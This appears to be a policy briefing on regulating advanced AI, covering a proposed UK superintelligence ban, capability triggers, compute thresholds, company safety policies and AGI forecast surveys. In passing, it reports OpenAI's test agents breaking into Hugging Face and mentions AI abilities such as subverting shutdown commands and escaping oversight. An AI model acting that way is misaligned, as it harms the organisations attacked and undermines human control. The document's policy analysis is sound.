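The bill's second reading, when MPs debate its principle, was due on 13 November. It apparently got no debate that day. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a debate due on 19 November as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. A private member's bill can stall for lack of debate without anyone voting against it.

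### Can such a definition work before the harm?

On paper, a law covering systems that "can" defeat the police or the army could be enforced before any attack, because it requires only the ability. Proving that ability is harder, because a prosecutor would have to convince a court without letting the system try. Simulated attacks would provide some evidence, but the developer could reply that real police officers would have noticed and responded.

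The definition may also cover systems that nobody would call superintelligent, because it doesn't require a system to act by itself or to outperform people at anything. In November 2026 a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions led the government to take some services offline, and Burnham said AI tools had enabled it, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). If a court thought the disruption had seriously damaged national security, a lawyer could argue that those tools already met the definition.

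Other wordings have different faults. Sobel had earlier proposed a "kill switch", a power to shut down data centres in an emergency. The definition in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* covers only systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". That excludes ordinary hacking tools, but a prosecutor would have even more to prove in advance. In the United States, Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* reports that the bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also covers systems with dangerous abilities "like subverting shutdown commands". A laboratory can test for that ability, but a system might have it long before it could threaten a government.

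The precursor rules make Sobel's bill more workable, since officials can count chips and measure hacking skill without deciding whether anything is superintelligent. But they cover much more than the ban itself. A model that gets better at programming will usually get better at breaking into computers, and the draft would require developers to manage even harmless abilities that might carry over. Read strictly, that would restrict a large part of general AI development, although ControlAI's head, Miotti, says in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the campaign is "not about AI in general". The ban on automated research might also affect current work, since Amodei says AI systems are already helping to build their successors. Parliament could use the bill to act before harm occurs, but mainly by restricting what developers do now, and it would have to judge whether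 those restrictions are justified.

### Developers abroad

The draft creates no offence for work done wholly outside the UK. It could affect Google DeepMind, which is based in London, but a company could move the work to California, where most of DeepMind's rivals already are.

Miotti accepts that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so he wants national bans to lead to international agreements. The draft would oblige the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide ban and to convene ministers from other countries at least twice a year, but it can't make other governments agree. Burnham hopes that the G20 countries will sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in November 2027, but President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. Until other countries join, a British ban would remove little of the risk, though it might give British negotiators more credibility.

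Rules about selling AI reach further because they can bind foreign companies. Max Tegmark, a physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told the Canadian committee that American companies would threaten to leave a country that required safety tests but then stay, as OpenAI did in the EU. He is probably right about large markets. But a condition of sale doesn't cover accidents in a foreign laboratory before a system goes on sale, such as the Hugging Face attack.

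### Reporting, testing and the power to pause

A legislature can accept the precautionary argument and still reject prohibition. In its November 2026 report, *Guardrails for Growth*, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for an AI safety and security bill, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Developers would have to report incidents and near misses, and testers would have a legal right to access models. A new regulator, separate from AISI, could pause high-risk training or prohibit a model's release. Amodei had proposed something similar in June, comparing advanced models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests.

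The regulator would not need a definition of superintelligence, because it would judge one model at a time, and it could lift a pause if the evidence changed. Someone would still have to decide what counts as "high-risk", and the committee listed missing risk thresholds among the gaps in British law. But a mistake would do less harm than it would under a ban. The committee wants the bill in the next parliamentary session, which is unlikely to begin before late 2027, according to Mondaq.

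Miotti thinks merely slowing AI development would do nothing about the threat of extinction. That is true only if researchers could not use the extra time to make AI controllable. Krueger told the Canadian committee that no amount of investment was likely to solve the control problem in the foreseeable future, whereas Amodei believes safe AI is possible. The choice between a pause and a ban depends largely on which of them is right, so a committee could usefully ask every technical witness that question.

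Acting early also risks a false alarm. If 2031 passes without superintelligence, opponents of regulation will cite Krueger's five-year forecast, and legislators may take the next warning less seriously. Even an accurate forecast has this problem. If the chance of disaster is 10%, no disaster will happen nine times out of ten, and many people will then think the law was unnecessary, even if it was wise. Incident reporting would at least have helped against ordinary AI-assisted crime in the meantime, while a ban would have fewer benefits to justify its burdens.

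If a committee doesn't tie its case for acting to a date, no missed deadline can discredit that case. AISI took this approach in its advice to Burnham. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, AISI said it was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress but warned that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them. But a legislature can't tell from such a warning when to act.

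## The case for fixing triggers in advance

A trigger is a condition, set in advance, that obliges someone to take a specified action once it is met. People who expect strong AI in three years and people who expect it in thirty are unlikely to agree on how strict the law should be today, but they might agree on what should happen if a model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent. Supporters of triggers want legislatures to write such agreements down now, while the question is hypothetical and nobody has a finished product at stake. A committee would then know when to act, which it can't learn from a general warning like AISI's.

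### Karnofsky's if-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky explained if-then commitments in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research organisation that works on international affairs. He had helped develop the idea the year before and had been urging AI companies to adopt it. A developer making such a commitment promises to put certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay releasing or even developing the model until they are in place. A regulator could impose the same condition by law.

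Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. Few people know how to make such a weapon, and few of those want to. A model that advised as well as a human expert would make that knowledge available to anyone who could use the model. He therefore sets a "tripwire" at a model that gives a malicious user a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. His notes specify that the user might have a college education, $50,000 and six months but no deep expertise, and that a "substantial chance" might mean more than 10%.

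Once a model has this ability, its developer may offer it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting such advice. The developer must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, well enough that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Anyone who has the weights may be able to undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that can't meet both conditions should not release the model or even keep it.

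The ideal test would give novices the model and some basic equipment, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model, but nobody can run that experiment. Testers could instead set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty using a harmless microbe, or ask the model expert questions. A model that does badly on the questions is probably far from the tripwire, but one that does well may or may not be close. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, with safeguards becoming compulsory when tests suggest that a model is nearing the tripwire.

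He thinks such a commitment could appeal to both camps. People who expect the capability soon will expect serious safeguards soon, while people who expect it late or never will expect to pay for little more than the tests. That is an advantage over a law that burdens everyone from the day it passes. But the compromise settles only when to act, and the two camps must also agree on which measures to take. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, oppose licences and bans on open-weight models, and could object just as much if a tripwire brought those measures in.

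Karnofsky concedes other limits. If-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. No test can fully rule out a capability, and voluntary promises won't stop companies from racing towards large profits. He guessed in 2024 that regulators might have practices worth writing into law in "two or so years", which would be about now. He also warned that the commitments might not be ready if dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years.

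### What can serve as a trigger

A law can use other conditions besides a model's capabilities.

| Kind of trigger | Example | When officials would know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Training takes more than 10²⁵ operations | Before or during training | Poor guide to what the model can do |
| Measured capability | The model breaks into a defended test network unaided | Once testers have access | Tests can miss an ability or overstate it |
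| Incidents | An AI agent attacks an outside organisation | After the event | Too late for irreversible harm |
| Deployment | A model has 10,000 business customers | After release | Misses what happens inside laboratories |
| Economic effects | Office employment falls by a set amount | Months or years later | Hard to attribute to AI |

Compute is the easiest of these to count. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single step of arithmetic. Ten thousand AI chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 29 days to do 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) of them. A developer can work out the total before training starts, so a compute trigger can bring officials in before the model exists.

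But compute measures how much computation went into training a model rather than what the model can do. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, then after two years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using a ninth of the computation, well below the threshold.

Triggers based on incidents do not depend on forecasts. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they showed that AI agents could hack a company. A trigger based on deployment would have missed those agents, because OpenAI was still testing them. Economic triggers are slower still and harder to interpret, since a fall in junior hiring may have more to do with interest rates than with AI.

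### The British criteria of 2024

In February 2024, Rishi Sunak's government published something close to a trigger for legislation. In the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a response to a public consultation, ministers said they would consider binding rules for the most capable general-purpose systems if all of these were true:

- existing safeguards were no longer adequate
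- ministers had identified measures that would reduce the risks in a targeted way
- they were not confident enough that every relevant company would carry out its voluntary commitments effectively
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks
- they were confident that new rules would significantly reduce risk without "unduly dampening innovation and competition"

Ministers judge whether each condition on the list is met, and none has a number, test or date attached, so an outsider could never show that the time to act had come. Even if ministers agreed that it had, they had promised only to "consider" acting. They had arguably partly conceded one condition already, since the same document says that many existing laws and regulators' remits "may not effectively mitigate the risks" of these systems.

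The UK government proposed using "dynamic thresholds" to decide whom any rules would cover. These would combine training compute with tests of capability in risky areas. But the government left open when to intervene, and at what stage a pause in development might be necessary.

Three months later, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) asked for criteria specifying which measures of model performance, how much training compute and what other factors would trigger a decision to legislate. It also asked the next government to lay a public review before Parliament every quarter, summarising relevant technical developments and assessing whether the criteria had been met.

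The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, called the British approach "all eyes, no hands" because the government had equipped itself to watch for risks but not to prevent them. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin called the criteria the policy version of "Manyana" (mañana, Spanish for "tomorrow").

Labour won the general election that July and replied to the committee in January 2025. The new government agreed that AI-specific legislation was needed and promised to consult soon, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Whittaker expected the consultation in spring 2025 in *Governance of AI*, his summary for the law firm Burges Salmon. He doesn't mention any agreement to quarterly reviews.

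A year later ministers were again promising legislation only "where necessary", and the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no bill on the most advanced models. Labour had accepted the need for a law without saying that the criteria had been met. It then introduced no such law and did not explain what had changed. Quarterly reviews could not have forced ministers to legislate, but they would have made it hard for them to change position without explaining why.

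### The EU's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts a trigger in the law itself. Under the Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This test is hard to apply directly, so the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP meets it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will.

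A developer may contest the presumption by arguing that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below the line, using evidence such as test results and numbers of users. The developer of a model classed as posing systemic risk must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. A crude measure is tolerable for this purpose because a false alarm leads to some testing and paperwork for the developer, but it would be a poor basis for a ban.

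The Commission can change the number through a delegated act, without a new law. The European Parliament or the member states' governments can block the change within three months, or six if either asks for longer. The Act requires the Commission to make changes when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware, but sets no date, so the Commission decides when a change is necessary.

As training gets cheaper, it is unclear whether the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold should rise or fall. More developers will pass it, so raising it would keep officials focused on the leaders. But cheaper training also lets smaller models do what only the largest could do before, which is a reason to lower it. A legislature that delegates the power to update a threshold should say whether it wants to cover the most advanced models or every model above a fixed level of danger.

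The EU's threshold is in a statute, which is harder to revoke than an executive order. In 2023 President Biden used an executive order to require reports on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

### California on choosing a threshold

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 partly because it covered models based on their size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) compares thresholds based on the developer (such as its size), the resources used to make the model (such as compute), the model's own properties (such as test results) and its effect on the world (such as the number of users). It weighs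 how early each becomes known, how easy it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it.

The group found no threshold that suits every rule and advised legislators to start from each rule's purpose. It generally opposed thresholds based only on the developer, since a small company can build a powerful model. It considered compute the most attractive measure of cost, but thought it usually worked best combined with another measure. It found thresholds based on risk tests or observed effects promising, but saw practical problems with them. It also wanted legislators to provide for replacing the measure itself, not just changing the number.

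California's next law, SB 53, followed some of this advice in 2025. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. A state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. The revenue test protects small firms from heavy costs, as critics of early regulation wanted. It would also exempt a laboratory from these duties if it had raised billions from investors but not yet sold anything, even though it could build a model just as dangerous as a rival's.

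### What happened when companies reached their triggers

Before any of its models reached its most serious trigger, OpenAI changed how it would respond to one that did. In the first version of its safety policy, which it published in December 2023 and Karnofsky described for the Carnegie Endowment, OpenAI rated models from "low" to "critical" in four categories of risk. It would not develop a model further if the model still rated "critical" with safeguards in place. Under the April 2025 version, it would halt development at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. For cyberattack, a Critical model was roughly one that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

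On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, though that hold also followed the Hugging Face attack. On 1 September it declared Astra its first Critical model for cyberattack, and two days later began supplying it to selected organisations. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities.

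The trigger had consequences, but OpenAI had written the definition, run the tests that led to the declaration, chosen the safeguards and decided that they were enough. Even under the 2023 policy, OpenAI could have argued that Astra was no longer "critical" once it had safeguards, though someone who had read only that policy might have expected development to stop.

Anthropic removed a trigger outright. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, set required safeguards for different levels of capability. The policy implied, in words that PC Gamer quotes, that the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Firstpost reported that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to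 avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies instead on a roadmap of safety work, published risk reports and outside review. When it announced the policy, Anthropic (2026) said it was reinforcing what had worked and making its decisions more transparent. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word.

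Karnofsky foresaw the problem in 2024, when he suggested that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause, freeing a company if a rival without such commitments came close to building more capable models. Such a clause is defensible for a company, since a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But the promise then lapses when competition is fiercest. Anthropic's later delay in training its next model shows that a company may pause without having promised to, but legislators can't base their plans on such a pause.

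These policies matter to legislators because they became a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish its safety framework and follow it. It may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California can therefore penalise a company for ignoring its own trigger, but not simply for changing it. Anthropic revised its policy three more times between early April and late May 2026.

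### A separate trigger for each kind of policy

One trigger could not suit every kind of policy, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review for RAND, an American research organisation. (Language models did most of the drafting, while the researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

Sarma and colleagues argue that security rules should respond to a model's demonstrated capabilities, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone is selling it. Officials would need access to models before release. They should also plan for the shorter of the plausible timelines, since building a testing centre too early would do much less harm than failing to anticipate a weapon.

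Support for research, computing infrastructure and training needs no trigger. These take years to produce results, and a government that stops and starts funding with every new forecast wastes much of the money. Help for displaced workers can wait for observable changes in jobs, wages and productivity. But governments need years to build retraining schemes and better unemployment insurance, so an economic trigger works only if these programmes already exist when it is met.

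The review also proposes two triggers for governments to revise any plan that assumes strong AI is far off: AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks by themselves, or they have substantially automated more than half of AI research.

Yet Sarma and colleagues would use such indicators for regular assessment, and they warn against treating them as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. They say thresholds are hard to specify beforehand, people dispute their significance when a system reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and mastered tests meant to stay difficult for years, and policy did not change dramatically in response.

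This history shows how easily people choose the wrong milestone. A law restricting any model able to pass the bar exam would have taken effect in 2023, though passing is weak evidence that a model can do legal work. The history doesn't prove that automatic triggers fail, since no government had promised to act when a model passed the exam.

### Drafting a trigger

A legislator's first attempt at a trigger for cyberattack might read:

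> If an AI model becomes able to seriously disrupt critical infrastructure without significant human involvement, its developer must not release it until adequate safeguards are in place.

Many members could vote for that sentence, but a regulator would struggle to enforce it. "Serious", "significant" and "adequate" are all open to argument. The clause doesn't say who decides what the model is able to do, so the developer would decide first and the regulator would have to prove it wrong. It also applies only to release, which would have been too late for Hugging Face. A tighter version, with AISI as the Institute, might run:

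> (1) A developer that plans to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must notify the Institute before training and give it access to the model for testing. (2) If the model, without human help, takes control of a test network that meets the standard in Schedule 1 in at least three of ten attempts, and a second team obtains the same result, the Institute must publish a notice within seven days. (3) From the date of the notice, the developer must not release the model or connect it to outside networks until the Institute certifies that the model meets the safeguards in Schedule 2. This restriction ends after 90 days unless the Secretary of State renews it and gives Parliament reasons. (4) If the developer refuses access, subsection (3) applies as if the Institute had published a notice. (5) The Institute must propose a revised Schedule 1 every 12 months, and Parliament must vote on it. The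 old Schedule applies until Parliament approves a new one.

Anyone can check whether a model succeeded in three attempts out of ten, but lawyers could still dispute whether it had "human help" if it used hacking software that people wrote. The precise wording also narrows the clause, so a model that shut down a hospital by tricking an employee, without ever controlling a network, would not meet the condition.

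The second team is there to reduce false alarms. Suppose the Institute tests 40 models in a year, only one of which is dangerous, and the test is right 95% of the time for dangerous and harmless models alike. It will probably catch the dangerous one, but it will also flag about two of the 39 harmless ones, so around two alarms in three will be false. If a second test is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes, requiring both tests to flag a model means only about one alarm in ten will be false. It also roughly doubles the chance of missing the dangerous model, from 5% to almost 10%. The two teams would probably make some of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

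The 90-day limit also protects a developer from a mistaken notice. But it makes release the default, so a minister under pressure from industry could allow a dangerous model's release by doing nothing. A legislature more worried about catastrophe than delay would leave the limit out.

A developer could evade the clause by training just under 10²⁶ FLOP or by submitting a weakened copy. Sarma and colleagues recount that the version of Llama 4 Meta entered in a public ranking was specially tuned and substantially different from the one it had released. Critics accused Meta of trying to make its model look better, whereas a developer facing this clause would want its model to look worse. The law would need penalties for submitting a different model, and testers with the skill and time to draw out a model's best performance. The Institute should publish the standard for the test network but keep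 the network itself secret, so that nobody can train a model to fail on it.

A trigger that depends on testing cannot work if testers lack access to the models. In 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was troubled by reports that AISI was struggling to get access to companies' future models. It asked the government to disclose which ones AISI had been unable to test. According to Whittaker, the reply was that many of the details were commercially sensitive. Under subsection (4), a British developer would gain nothing by refusing access. A developer abroad could still keep its model out of Britain and carry on, as it could under Sobel's proposed ban.

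The compute threshold in subsection (1) would probably go out of date first. It decides only which models the Institute sees, but the test is never applied to a model below it. The Institute would therefore need a power like the European Commission's to call in a smaller model that gave cause for concern. Subsection (5) requires a yearly vote on the test. An expiry date would also force a vote, but it would allow a government that disliked the trigger to abolish it by letting the date pass.

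### Keeping a trigger once someone has reached it

People agree to triggers when keeping to them requires no sacrifice. By the time a model reaches the trigger, its developer may have spent billions of dollars, its rivals are close behind, and someone will argue that the rule was meant for a different situation. The record so far supports the critics who expect triggers to be weakened or abandoned at that point. But OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government each set their own condition, judged whether it had been met, and were free to change it.

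Supporters of triggers reply that the law should make the response automatic, require independent measurement, and set review dates in advance. Britain already does something similar with inflation. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the 2% target, the Governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the Chancellor explaining why and what the Bank will do, but this requirement doesn't dictate an interest rate. The Office for National Statistics calculates the figure, so the Bank can't avoid the duty by disputing it, and the government restates the target every year.

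One way to reconcile automatic duties with the RAND review's warning about trip wires is to limit the automatic part to small, easily reversed steps, such as a published notice, a statement to Parliament or a short hold on release, and let people who know the circumstances decide on anything larger. A false alarm then does limited damage. But where a model might cause irreversible harm within days, a statement to Parliament would be too weak, and the hold has to come first.

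A later Parliament could repeal a trigger set in an Act by a simple majority, but the government would have to ask for that vote in public. Today it can leave the most capable models unregulated without a vote.

A select committee can't enact even the mildest of these duties, but it can set triggers for itself. It could announce that whenever a company declares that a model has reached its highest level of risk, the committee will question the company and the minister within a month. Under that rule, OpenAI's declaration about Astra on 1 September would have led to a hearing by the start of October.

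## Can expert surveys tell a committee how near strong AI is?

A committee that had set triggers for action would not need a date for strong AI. Most committees haven't, so members ask witnesses when it will arrive, and witnesses often answer with a year from a survey of experts. These surveys are good evidence of what specialists believe and how much they disagree, but much weaker evidence of when anything will happen. Relying on a single year from a survey can make a committee too relaxed or too alarmed.

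### How opinions become a date

Expert elicitation is a structured way of getting probabilities from specialists and combining them. The longest-running example in this field comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace and colleagues' report on the 2023 round shows how many choices go into turning researchers' opinions into the forecast year that a newspaper prints.

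In 2023 the survey's organisers wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone they could contact who had published at six leading venues for AI research. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about extinction had no special reason to reply. The organisers also paid respondents and sent reminders. 2,778 people took part, or 15% of those contacted.

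The organisers then tested draft questions on volunteers, who talked through what they thought each one meant. They also wrote several versions of some questions and gave each respondent one version at random, to see whether the wording changed the answers.

The form of the question changed experts' answers a great deal. Some respondents were asked for the years by which machines would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Others were asked for the chance of this happening within 10, 20 and 40 years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the raw answers. Among respondents asked for years, the median answer (the middle one when all are ranked) gave a 50% chance by 2043, 20 years away. Among those asked for probabilities, the median was only 30% for 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years,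 in 2063. Respondents were assigned a version at random, so asking for a year instead of a probability made the median forecast about two decades earlier.

Each respondent gives only three points, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. To compare respondents, analysts fit a curve to each person's points, which gives a probability for every year. Grace and colleagues used a standard curve, the gamma distribution, which has only two adjustable numbers and so can't always pass through three points. Adamczewski found that one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. He replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that match every answer exactly, but this barely changed the overall result.

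The last step, combining the curves, matters much more. Suppose five experts put the chance of strong AI by 2045 at 2%, 5%, 10%, 60% and 90%. The mean is about 33% and the median is 10%. The two highest answers pull up the mean, but the median would still be 10% if both had been 11%. Grace and colleagues used the mean. Adamczewski used the median, though he had "very low" confidence that this was an improvement. He also combined the answers about tasks with those about occupations, while Grace and colleagues reported them separately.

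| 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, pooled by the mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, pooled by the mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, pooled by the median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Grace and colleagues published 2116 for the middle figure in the second row. Adamczewski got 2110 when he ran the calculation again.)

A witness could truthfully cite 2047, 2073 or 2110 from this one survey as the year by which the odds reach 50%. None of the three dates shows how much the researchers disagreed. Adamczewski estimates that a quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance of full automation by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%.

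### The move from 2047 to 2042

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the organisers sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a 10% response rate. They analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing those from people they had invited by mistake. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the project's 2023 survey was larger.

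| Survey taken in | Respondents | Even odds that machines can do every task | Even odds that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers estimated that a 50% chance of strong AI was 45 years away, in 2061. By 2024 they estimated 18 years, or 2042. The estimated date had moved 19 years earlier, with 12 of those years coming between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after the release of ChatGPT. AI Impacts also widened its survey from two publication venues to six in 2023, but it has kept its questions almost identical, which makes the trend more informative than any single date. The latest five-year shift is less certain than the twelve-year one because the response rate fell from 15% to 10% and the mix of respondents may have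 changed.

All these dates assume that science continues without major disruption, so they don't account for the chance of events such as a large war. They are also old. A committee that quotes 2042 in November 2026 is quoting what researchers thought almost two years earlier, before several generations of models existed.

### Why "every occupation" comes so much later

When the 2024 survey asked about machines doing every occupation rather than every task, the year by which respondents gave even odds moved from 2042 to 2098. This is hard to explain, because occupations are made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job too.

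Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain the gap, but the question asks only when machines "could be built" to do any occupation better and more cheaply. Some respondents may still have read it as requiring deployment. Or "every task" may make people think of puzzles and tests, while "every occupation" makes them think of nurses, plumbers and priests. According to Portfolio, the organisers say it is unclear why the difference is so large. *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi's commentary on the 2023 results, has a section headed "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions".

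Researchers evidently have no settled date that a well-worded question could extract, and many are probably working out an answer for the first time as they fill in the form. Adamczewski found that others had reported the forecast for tasks far more widely than the later one for occupations, so a committee has probably heard only the earlier date and should ask for both.

### Panels of forecasters

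AI researchers know how the technology works, but few have practice at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore also surveys superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate in forecasting competitions. Its monthly panel includes them alongside leading AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happens, the median forecast for the year of agreement was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. These forecasts use the institute's strict definition of AGI, and the panel could take a while to notice AGI and agree that it exists after someone builds it.

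Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, gives much earlier dates. In late July 2026, its median forecast was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", with more than 1,800 forecasters on each question. Sarma and colleagues say that by 2025, forecasts on such questions had dropped from about 50 years away to about five, even where the test includes robotics.

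Metaculus forecasters volunteer, and many of them follow AI closely because they expect it to matter. The site's questions also set specific tests, which a system could pass while still being unable to do many people's jobs. But forecasters can change their answers at any time, so the site reflects new evidence within days. A committee could use Metaculus to see whether opinion is changing, and the institute's panel for a considered estimate under a demanding definition.

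### Why 2050 is not the year of even odds

It is tempting to shorten the panel's answer to "experts expect AGI in 2050". But that year applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert saw a one in five chance that it won't. To get the overall chance by 2050, multiply the chance that it arrives at all this century by the chance that, if it does, it comes by 2050:

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

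So the experts' answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.80 × 0.625 = 0.50), which happens some time after 2050, but these two figures aren't enough to work out when. The calculation is approximate because the expert who gave the middle answer to one question may not have given the middle answer to the other.

The same correction applies whenever a witness says "if it happens, I'd expect 2040". A witness who gives AGI a 30% chance of ever arriving can say that and still think the chance of it arriving by 2040 is only 15%.

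### The chance within one parliament

Members of a parliament that lasts up to five years mostly need to know what could happen before the next election or soon after it. The year by which survey respondents give strong AI a 50% chance of arriving is a poor guide to this. Someone who hears "2047" may conclude that the problem can be left to a later parliament, even though the same respondents saw a fair chance of strong AI arriving much sooner.

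A lower point on the curve is more useful. In 2023, researchers gave a 20% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2031, eight years later. If the risk is the same every year, an 80% chance of no strong AI in eight years implies about an 87% chance of none in five (0.80^(5/8)). The chance that it arrives within a five-year parliament is therefore about 13%.

Assuming an equal risk each year is a simplification, but it fits these answers well. It implies a 49% chance by 2047, compared with the published 50%. The same method gives rough results for the other forecasts.

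| Forecast | Figure used | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Every task (2023 survey) | 20% by 2031 | 13% |
| Every task (2024 survey) | 50% by 2042 | 18% |
| Every occupation (2023 survey) | 20% by 2051 | 4% |
| Tasks and occupations together (Adamczewski) | 20% by 2048 | 4% |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute's experts) | 40% by 2050 | 10% |

The 4% on the fourth line is probably too high because it assumes an equal chance each year, while Adamczewski's curve rises slowly at first and faster later. The last line has a similar weakness, since it works back from a date 24 years away. A committee should ask a witness who has the full set of answers to read the chance directly off the curve.

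The estimates run from about one in 25 to almost one in five. If the risk is at the low end, a committee could reasonably limit itself to measures worth having anyway, such as incident reporting, but at the high end it would be hard to defend having no plan. Most of the difference comes from which question was asked, so members should settle which event worries them before they argue about its probability. The figures in the table all concern very general abilities, but narrower ones, such as advanced hacking, could do serious damage well before machines can do every job.

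### Who answers

Who replies can skew a survey's results. In 2023, 85% of the researchers contacted did not take part. If those who worry about AI were more likely to respond, the results would overstate how worried researchers are, and might also make the forecast dates for strong AI too early.

In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated how much response bias could have affected the results. About 40% of respondents had put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more. If worried researchers had been three times as likely to reply as the rest, the true share would be only about 20%. That would be a large correction, but thousands of AI researchers would still hold that view.

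AI Impacts has some evidence that the bias is smaller than that. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of machines smarter than people gave a median 5% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as respondents overall. People who had done their first degree in Asia replied less often than average and tended to expect strong AI sooner, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the forecast date earlier. This evidence can't rule out bias from an unmeasured cause, but it makes a huge distortion unlikely.

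Better response rates wouldn't fix one gap in the survey. It draws on people who publish papers, and the companies at the frontier now publish less of their work. Portfolio reports that their researchers are therefore probably under-represented. Their opinions are worth having because they have seen the newest models, but should be treated with care because their employers gain from the belief that strong AI is near.

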